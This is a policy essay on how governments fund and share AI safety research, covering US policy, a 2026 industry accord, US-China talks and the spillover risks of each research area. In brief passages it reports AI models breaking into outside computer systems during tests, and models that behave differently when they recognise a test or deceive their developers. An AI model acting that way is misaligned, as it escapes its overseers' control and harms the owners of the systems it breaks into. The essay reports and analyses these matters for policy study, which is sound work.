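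The administration's other policies both encourage and restrict foreign use of American AI. In the Action Plan it supports open American models, partly because it wants the rest of the world to build on them. It also wants to guard against foreign adversaries who exploit American AI, through export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). An executive order of June 2026 repeated the concern about theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he feared it would hinder American companies, telling reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune, 2026).

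An agency following all of this would probably leave general methods open and restrict the results of applying them to military systems. That would suit most university research. Methods that made models markedly more capable as well as easier to understand would be harder to classify, because an official could plausibly either leave them open or restrict them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

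On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang of Nvidia. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

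Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
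4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves room for laws later. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

At first the accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

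None of these commitments requires a company or the government to fund safety research, or to share it. Companies will have to spend money on controls and auditors, and some may do new research to meet their own standards, but they can keep the results private. The commitments come closest to sharing with a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, which will be a club good if the companies circulate them only among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already gone further by contributing to Britain's Alignment Project.

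The accord might still increase demand for open research, because auditors need reliable ways to test a company's controls, and it would be wasteful for each to invent its own methods. A federal task force could also recommend public funding. It adopted its charter in October 2026 and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability". Any such funding would probably have to be justified by benefits to the United States, since Trump had just rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

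## China's funding and the US–China talks of 2026

China also pays for AI safety research and publishes some of it, so American researchers can use the published work for free too. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about the dangers of AI, but they did not agree to fund any research together.

### What China pays for and gives away

The Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI safety, so that spending cannot be compared directly with the funding for Britain's Alignment Project. The money comes mainly through general science grants and the budgets of state-backed laboratories and universities, which also fund work on many other subjects.

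In 2021, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, roughly equivalent to America's NSF, began a research plan on explainable and general-purpose AI. It covers the principles behind deep learning (the method used to build modern AI systems), new AI methods, and the use of AI in science. Some of this is interpretability research, but the plan is also meant to make AI more capable, so counting all of it as safety spending would be as misleading as counting all of America's NAIRR that way.

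The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so most of the research money presumably stays in its members' own budgets.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which used Britain's Inspect to test AI agents, has published its own evaluations of extreme risks. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. The laboratory tested American models as well as Chinese ones, so American companies got a free outside evaluation of their own products, paid for with Chinese public money.

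Westerners also use Chinese tools. Meta has recommended OpenCompass, the laboratory's open testing framework, to developers starting work with its Llama models. Peking University, a state university, released BeaverTails, a set of more than 300,000 questions and answers labelled for safety. Researchers at Georgia Tech in the United States have used it to study how to stop people from training the safeguards out of a model. BeaverTails is less open than Inspect because its licence forbids commercial use.

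China's largest contribution to foreign safety researchers is probably its open models, though companies paid for most of them. A laboratory that cannot inspect the internals of the best American models can download a Chinese model and study its internals, as users of NDIF do with DeepSeek-R1. The motive is mostly commercial. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), explains that China releases models openly to embed them in technology at home and abroad.

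### The Geneva meeting of 2024

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about AI. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Singer, the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, but the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander also blame this mismatch for the talks drifting into politics and trade.

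The meeting achieved something if it helped to produce President Biden and President Xi's statement later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the dialogue with that result. But each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

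### The Beijing and Washington summits

Talks resumed after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their systems against the attacks Mythos had made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Glasswing is therefore a club good, but the danger it addresses extends beyond its members. Criminals with a similar model could attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one.

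When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but the next reported discussion took place in New York on 20 September. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led economic and trade talks there, and their teams also discussed AI.

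Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh item. The governments would establish an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House version beside the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, but the White House version uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and sets the exchange for "by November".

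It was unclear which incidents would lead either government to use the channel or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is partly a research problem, because if an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese computer system during a badly isolated test, Chinese officials need some way to tell the accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

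### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. China had not publicly listed either subject. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for a separate session.

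Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, amid friction over American chip restrictions. There was also friction over an allegation of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's chief executive, which China called groundless. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

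The presidents talked about AI in November, but by early December there was no public sign that the experts had held a separate session, and neither government had published any technical results. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The official statements of 2026 came no closer to joint research than this:

| Date | Source | What it promised or proposed |
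|---|---|---|
| May | Chinese government, after the Beijing summit | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| September | Both governments, after the Washington summit | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Bessent's speech | An exchange of best practices for testing models |
| 19 November | Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

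None of these mentions joint research, shared funding or a common laboratory. Bessent's exchange of best practices could include research results, but the two governments could also satisfy it by describing methods they had already published.

### Whether talks depend on an American lead

Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States could have these discussions because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). According to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), he also thought the lead explained China's interest in guardrails, and said keeping that lead was "of utmost importance". On this reasoning, the country that is ahead can talk without fearing that its rival will overtake it, and the rival has a reason to listen.

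The American lead has since shrunk, at least on benchmark scores. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15 per cent behind their American rivals early in the year, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind by October. These scores can understate the American lead, because companies hold back some of their strongest models. The talks continued despite the smaller lead, and the two governments agreed on more in September than in May.

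Under the funding test, the effect could go either way. As China catches up, an American government may put more weight (k) on any further Chinese gain. But more capable Chinese systems can also do more damage if they fail, which raises S, the American benefit from making them safer. In the earlier example, with S at 5, G at 6 and k at 0.5, publishing was worth an extra 5 − 3 = 2. If S rises to 8 and k to 1, it is still worth 8 − 6 = 2. Bessent's argument covers only k. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, bases his case for talks on S, since he expects Chinese models to soon have capabilities similar to Mythos's and pose comparable risks.

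Some former American officials support talks for a less cooperative reason, which is to learn about China's AI. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue gives Washington "visibility" into it. She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American scientists learned useful things from nuclear contacts too, but Chinese officials will share less if they expect their visitors to look for weaknesses.

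### The dispute over chips for safety

One possible bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its limits on chip exports and China would promise stronger safety measures. Each government would get something it wants. China went to Geneva seeking relief from export controls, and it might do more about safety if it got some.

Singer rejects the trade and says Washington was right to reject it in 2024. He does not set out a full case against it, but one follows from the rest of his argument. If China already regards extreme risks as real and is investing in its own tests for them, the United States does not need to offer chips in return for its cooperation. The trade would also favor China. Chips would directly help it build more powerful systems, which makes G large, and the United States could not easily get them back if China quietly neglected its promise to test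 its models carefully.

MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose any such bargain and want export controls kept out of the talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls to preserve the American lead but thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety. But McGuire would go further than they would and seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

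Separating safety talks from the dispute over chips protects the talks only if both sides accept the separation. A Chinese official could reasonably see American export controls as an attempt to hold China back and wonder why the same government wants to help make Chinese AI safer. MacCarthy and Schonander raise a similar concern when they warn Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict its open models, because China would see this as a hidden attempt to weaken its industry.

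### What the two sides could exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a regular exchange between technical experts in both governments, without negotiation. Each side would describe how it assesses and reduces a few risks, mainly cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The exchange would cover testing before release, alignment, and ways of containing models. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other adopting them too. MacCarthy and Schonander think trust is too low for anything more, but that red lines or limits on releasing models might come later.

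Under this approach, which Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls "parallel", neither government's contribution depends on the other's, so each will do only the work that is worth its cost to that government alone. The project in the earlier two-state example, which cost 10 and was worth 8 to each state, would go unfunded because it needed both states to pay.

It suits smaller problems better. Sheehan's examples are measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system and testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes that can contain advanced models. Britain has published software for that purpose, so American and Chinese engineers could begin by comparing how well it works and where it fails. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

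Singer thinks neither country should explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge it feeds them in fields such as biology. Britain draws a similar line between its open testing framework and its closed tests. Singer also wants the US government to consult AI companies so that officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets, but to stay alert to the companies' own interests.

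Several Chinese scholars also propose narrow exchanges, for somewhat different reasons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She argues that the idea of an AI race weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust, and that a malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack. Her proposals include technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises to rehearse for an AI emergency. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 nuclear statement with more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk.

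Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts more emphasis on equality. She wants both countries to share evaluation methods, techniques for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and ways of detecting deepfakes. But she says China would not accept a passive role in an assessment system that the United States designed alone. She also opposes a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included. That is an argument for publishing the results, since a method shared only by Washington and Beijing would be a club good that other countries could not use.

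Open models may be the best subject for shared research. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that keeping such models secure and aligned is an unsolved problem that would benefit from collaboration. Almost all Chinese models are open, and the Trump administration encourages open American ones, so both countries would gain from safeguards that are hard to remove. Otherwise, the non-state actors who worried Bessent in May could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards.

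Some experts also doubt how far any exchange could go. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event where Sheehan and Chan spoke that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for an arms-control agreement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

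### The Venice proposal for shared funds

Scientists from both countries had already proposed a more ambitious plan. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research through these funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. If that spending were $100 billion a year, 1 per cent would be $1 billion, more than 25 times the Alignment Project's total funding.

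The money would support basic safety research and verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about its AI systems without exposing its secrets. Suppose a government tests and approves a model, then later wants to know whether the company still uses it. The company could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, so inspectors could detect changes by comparing fingerprints, without seeing the weights. Proving that the company's computers were running the model they had checked would be harder. The scientists hoped that states might eventually use such methods to check one another's claims.

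Verification is unusually well suited to joint funding. It does little to make AI more powerful, so G is small, and it is most useful if both rivals trust it. China might suspect a hidden flaw in a method that American agencies developed alone, much as some Pakistani officials feared a kill switch in American nuclear locks. Chinese scientists would have less reason to distrust a method they helped design.

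No government has publicly set up such a fund with China. Britain's Alignment Project, which began ten months after the Venice meeting, has the most similar design because it also pools public and private money. But Britain runs it without a Chinese backer, and its launch announcement did not present it as a response to Venice. The US and Chinese presidents did not take up the idea at any of their three meetings in 2026.

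An American contribution might also conflict with the NSF's planned ban on projects with restricted foreign institutions, since a shared fund could well support some of those institutions. Congress or the agencies would then have to make an exception.

A more basic reason for the lack of interest is that governments need verification mainly when they have an agreement to verify, and Washington is not seeking one. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against even aiming for a binding treaty. But reliable verification methods could take years to develop, so if the two countries don't fund the research until they want an agreement, they may have no good way to check compliance.

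## What a rival gains from each kind of safety research

Proposals for American and Chinese experts to work together range from comparing tests to inventing ways for each country to check the other's promises. Some of this work would help a rival compete far more than the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research to see where cooperation would be least risky. None of the 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so the risks it covers are mainly those that would worry a Western government.

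### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which cooperation could harm a state:

- It could make AI more powerful everywhere, which a state may dislike if it hoped to be the only one to gain.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
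- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

In the funding test, G, the rival's competitive gain, includes both the risks of more powerful AI and the risks of helping the rival. The simple test leaves out the separate risks of exposed secrets and sabotage.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opening for harm |
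|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification covers ways of checking claims about AI systems. For example, an inspector could check a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model, but wouldn't learn from this how to train a better one. But an inspector who visits a data centre may also see how its owner protects it, and a partner could build a flaw into a verification tool that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

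Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. For example, two countries could agree on what counts as an "AI incident" so that each could understand the other's reports. This mostly means writing down what both already know. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour themselves.

Infrastructure includes both computers and software, which share one rating but carry very different risks. Researchers could use a shared computing centre to study the safety of very large models, but a partner could also tamper with it or use it to build something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, probably exposes no national secrets.

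Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to make a model perform as well as it can. They found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include this in their models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a score to aim for. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires sensitive expert knowledge, unlike testing it for false or biased answers.

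Verification and protocols appear easier because the parties can limit them to things they already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An evaluation is meant to discover something new, so the parties have a harder time agreeing in advance on what it may reveal.

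These ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues, not measurements, and none is worse than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperation, so the least risky area is not necessarily the best one to fund. A protocol that describes what a rival already does has a G close to zero, but S, the benefit from safer systems abroad, may be just as small. A better test for dangerous behaviour could be worth more despite its higher risk.

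The ratings would also change if a state simply published its research. A rival cannot insert a backdoor into software that it only downloads, and the publishing state decides which secrets to leave out. But the publishing state learns nothing about the rival's work in return.

### Interpretability and alignment methods

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability or alignment methods, but extending their four questions to these fields suggests that the main risk in both is capability spillover.

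Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. In RLHF, a model writes answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions. A government could not share the safety benefit while withholding the performance benefit, because both come from the same procedure.

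Other alignment methods may have less spillover. A reliable way to make a model stop when told to would add little to its ability to write software, though it might persuade a cautious customer to buy the model. Alignment research done on open models would generally expose few national secrets. But a rival could take a method for making models obey and use it for aims that the state funding the research opposes.

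Interpretability is harder to rate because a discovery about how a model works can be used in more than one way. Researchers who find the part of a model that makes it refuse dangerous requests could strengthen that part, and someone else could use the same finding to disable it. As with alignment, research on open models carries little risk of revealing secrets, but publishing details of a company's closed model would carry much more.

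A funder cannot always tell from a project's safety scores whether it is paying for safety or capability research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmark scores rose with general ability and the computing power used in training. A project that promises to raise one of those scores may therefore mostly make models more capable. But more capable models may simply do better on both kinds of test, so the correlation does not prove that safety research makes models more capable.

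### Evidence that interpretability improves performance

In a few cases, interpretability research has led to better models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers discovered induction heads, components that help a language model pick up patterns in the text it is given. An older type of model had no equivalent, and this directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer version that does. In another case, researchers identified the examples that were harming a robot's training, removed them, and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33 per cent of the original data.

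A Chinese company has also built on published findings about models' internals. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier words to draw on, and they often direct a large share of it to the first word of a text, whatever that word is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and several teams had already published explanations of it. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, working mainly at Alibaba, tested more than 30 ways of adding a gate, a small component that filters what attention passes on.

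In its best position, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first word from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. It raised the score of a model with 15 billion weights on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 58.8 to 60.8. It also made training more stable and increased running time by less than 2 per cent. Qiu and colleagues used the earlier findings to help explain why the gate worked, but they do not say that interpretability gave them the idea. They released their code and models, so American companies could use a Chinese improvement for free.

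Copying such an improvement can still be expensive. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, finds similar benefits across several designs but notes that developers have to train a gated model from scratch. A rival therefore needs a lot of computing power before it gains anything, and American chip controls may limit its access to chips.

Developers can also use interpretability directly in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it is making something up, then rewards the model for correcting or withdrawing the claim. This reduced false claims by 58 per cent when the system could choose among 32 attempts at each answer. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell, so the result adds to both S and G. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026)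 reports other early successes of this kind, but says that systematically turning such findings into better training methods is still a challenge.

These successes are unusual. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to be more useful, acknowledge that many lines of research still haven't been shown to outperform simpler methods. Prompting a model or training it further often works better than changing its internals. Other researchers who cite interpretability papers mostly credit them for ideas, not for changing how they build models. The average paper probably gives a rival very little, but an occasional one may help a great deal, and it is hard to predict which.

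In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count malicious use among the risks of interpretability. They are also unsure whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. The safety benefit is therefore uncertain too, so it is harder to say that this benefit outweighs even a small G.

### RAND's advice and the Singapore Consensus

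*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, calls avoiding technical matters with China "the safer bet" and recommends discussing risk management and incident reporting instead. It describes three ways safety research could strengthen China. China could use RLHF to train models in Communist Party ideology. It could use a test of hacking skill to train hacking tools. It could also use interpretability findings to design more efficient models, which would especially help developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

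RAND adds that a driver with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. If Chinese AI became more reliable, China might use it in more weapons, where the remaining faults could start a crisis. American officials similarly worried that giving Pakistan nuclear locks might lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

One objection to withholding results is that China's researchers would soon make the same discoveries themselves. RAND partly accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress becomes much faster. This argument was stronger in January 2025, when the United States was further ahead. Withholding a result gains less time when the rival is close behind and working on the same problem.

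RAND still wants American experts to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, since the nuclear cases suggest that later cooperation may depend on it. It also thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three existing sets of AI rules all required some form of incident reporting. RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols, but a rule against all technical cooperation would also exclude verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider almost as safe as protocols. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND, so opinions there differed.

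More than 100 people from 11 countries took the opposite position at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), argues that competitors have "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying. The document suggests that rivals could share some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

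A second conference in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It repeats that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", but it defines areas of mutual interest more cautiously. The 2025 definition covered areas where developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, while the 2026 definition covers areas where collaborating has "minimal downside risks". Low risk is a reason not to object to collaboration, but it may not be a reason to fund it.

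The wide participation shows that scientists and engineers in rival countries can agree on what to study. It is weaker evidence about what governments will do, and the contributors in 2025 spoke only for themselves. The Consensus also relies on Bucknall and colleagues for its claim about mutual interest, and those colleagues include two of its own leading contributors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann. Boeing and Airbus are an imperfect comparison, because neither company has to fear that the other will use a safety improvement to win a war.

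### Using a safety gain to go faster

RAND's point about brakes applies to accidents as well as weapons. Suppose a foreign developer accepts a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and that this chance is proportional to how fast it develops new models. The developer then adopts a free safety method that halves the chance of an accident at any given speed. If it keeps working at its original speed, the chance falls to 2 per cent. If it works one and a half times as fast, the chance is 3 per cent. If it doubles its speed, the chance returns to 4 per cent, and the only lasting effect of the method is that a competitor develops models faster.

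This extra speed can reverse the decision to publish. In the earlier example, S was 5, G was 6 and k was 0.5, so publishing was worth 5 − 3 = 2. A developer that works one and a half times as fast uses up half the safety gain, so S falls to 2.5. Publishing is then worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, even before counting the extra speed as part of G.

A new safety method will lead a developer to speed up only if fear of accidents was holding it back. A developer that had been ignoring the danger has no new reason to speed up, so it may keep the whole safety gain if it adopts the method at all.

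In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each wants to finish first, but a catastrophe at any of them would ruin them all. The main version assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during the race, the top of the range Gan considers. If every company increased safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the computing power they could use to make AI more capable would cut it to 4.1 per cent.

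Safety work therefore helps in this model, but much less than slowing down. Part of the reason is that Gan's formula assumes a company with five times the computing power learns only about 1.6 times as much about safety. A breakthrough that was easy to copy could produce larger gains. The percentages come from an invented scenario, so they show how the forces interact but do not predict the real danger.

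Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. This supports openness only if publication is complete and immediate. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals that publish nothing can still read what others release.

A state that withholds useful research may make its rival less careful, if governments behave like the human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players who fell behind chose unsafe over safe development more often. The unsafe choice earned more right away and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. The players risked only their own winnings, though, whereas an AI accident could also harm the other side.

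### Warnings that prompt a rival to speed up

A published evaluation can help a rival without containing any useful method. If it shows that a model has a dangerous ability, it also shows that someone has built such a model. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China (and not the Jeffrey Ding who studied nuclear locks), analyses this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Ding (2026) models it as follows:

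1. A laboratory finds solid evidence that its model is dangerous. It also knows how advanced its research is, which its rival does not.
2. It decides whether to publish a warning, which costs it something. The warning proves the danger and reveals nothing else directly.
3. People who defend computer systems use the warning to make an accident less likely.
4. The rival decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. The proven danger makes haste more costly, but the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable.

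Ding assumes that advanced laboratories find dangers more often, that a rival can still catch up with them, and that they lose more if it tries. He also assumes that an accident would hurt both sides. Advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet about dangers more often than less advanced ones. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every laboratory had to report the dangers it found.

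A government might respond by paying laboratories to report. In Ding's model this produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. His worked example gives these results:

| Reward for reporting, in the model's units | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
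| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward makes everyone safer than no reward, but a large one does more harm than good. Officials would struggle to notice the problem from the warnings themselves. Up to a reward of 3.25, the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced stays at 60 per cent, even as the rival becomes much more likely to act.

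In Ding's model, a laboratory's voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if its only reason for giving them is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. It would accept the drawbacks of warning, including a faster rival, only if the protection were worth more. If outsiders also reward the laboratory for warning, its warnings may not reduce the risk. Public money for evaluations could have the same effect if it rewarded laboratories for publishing alarming results.

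There is little evidence from real companies. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos in April 2026 also included benchmark scores, so competitors could learn about its progress directly. Ding says public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. His clearer example of a company reacting to signs of progress is OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

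### The costs of partial openness

A government can also publish only part of its research. It could release its testing methods but keep the questions secret, as Britain does with its most sensitive tests. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests.

Outsiders cannot check secret test questions for mistakes, and a rival that wants to test for the same danger has to write its own. The rival may also distrust a bad result from a test it cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that can test a model while keeping the questions private. These might let a Chinese company run a British test on its model without seeing the questions, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

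Another option is to delay publication, which makes most sense when people can use the time to fix something. Anthropic, for example, sent details of unrepaired software flaws to those who could fix them before making the details public. Delay may also preserve a competitive lead of a few months, which RAND considers valuable.

But safety methods can go out of date quickly. If a method is useful for 18 months, a six-month delay in publishing it loses a third of the benefit from safer systems abroad. Researchers at home lose time too unless the government gives them early access. Celera's temporary restrictions on genes reduced later research even though everyone knew they would end. If the rival makes the same discovery during the delay, the government has given up some safety for no competitive advantage.

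Confidential channels let laboratories warn a limited group. Ding adds one to his model alongside public warnings. It reaches fewer defenders, but some advanced laboratories use it, and the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 per cent. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the reduction without the channel. These results assume that the rival does not learn of the private reports. Public warnings could still be safer than confidential reporting alone, because a private report protects only those who receive it.

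That is a serious drawback when the rival's own systems are in danger. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, had no Chinese members. Adding Chinese members would protect more systems but also reveal to the rival what the confidential channel was meant to hide.
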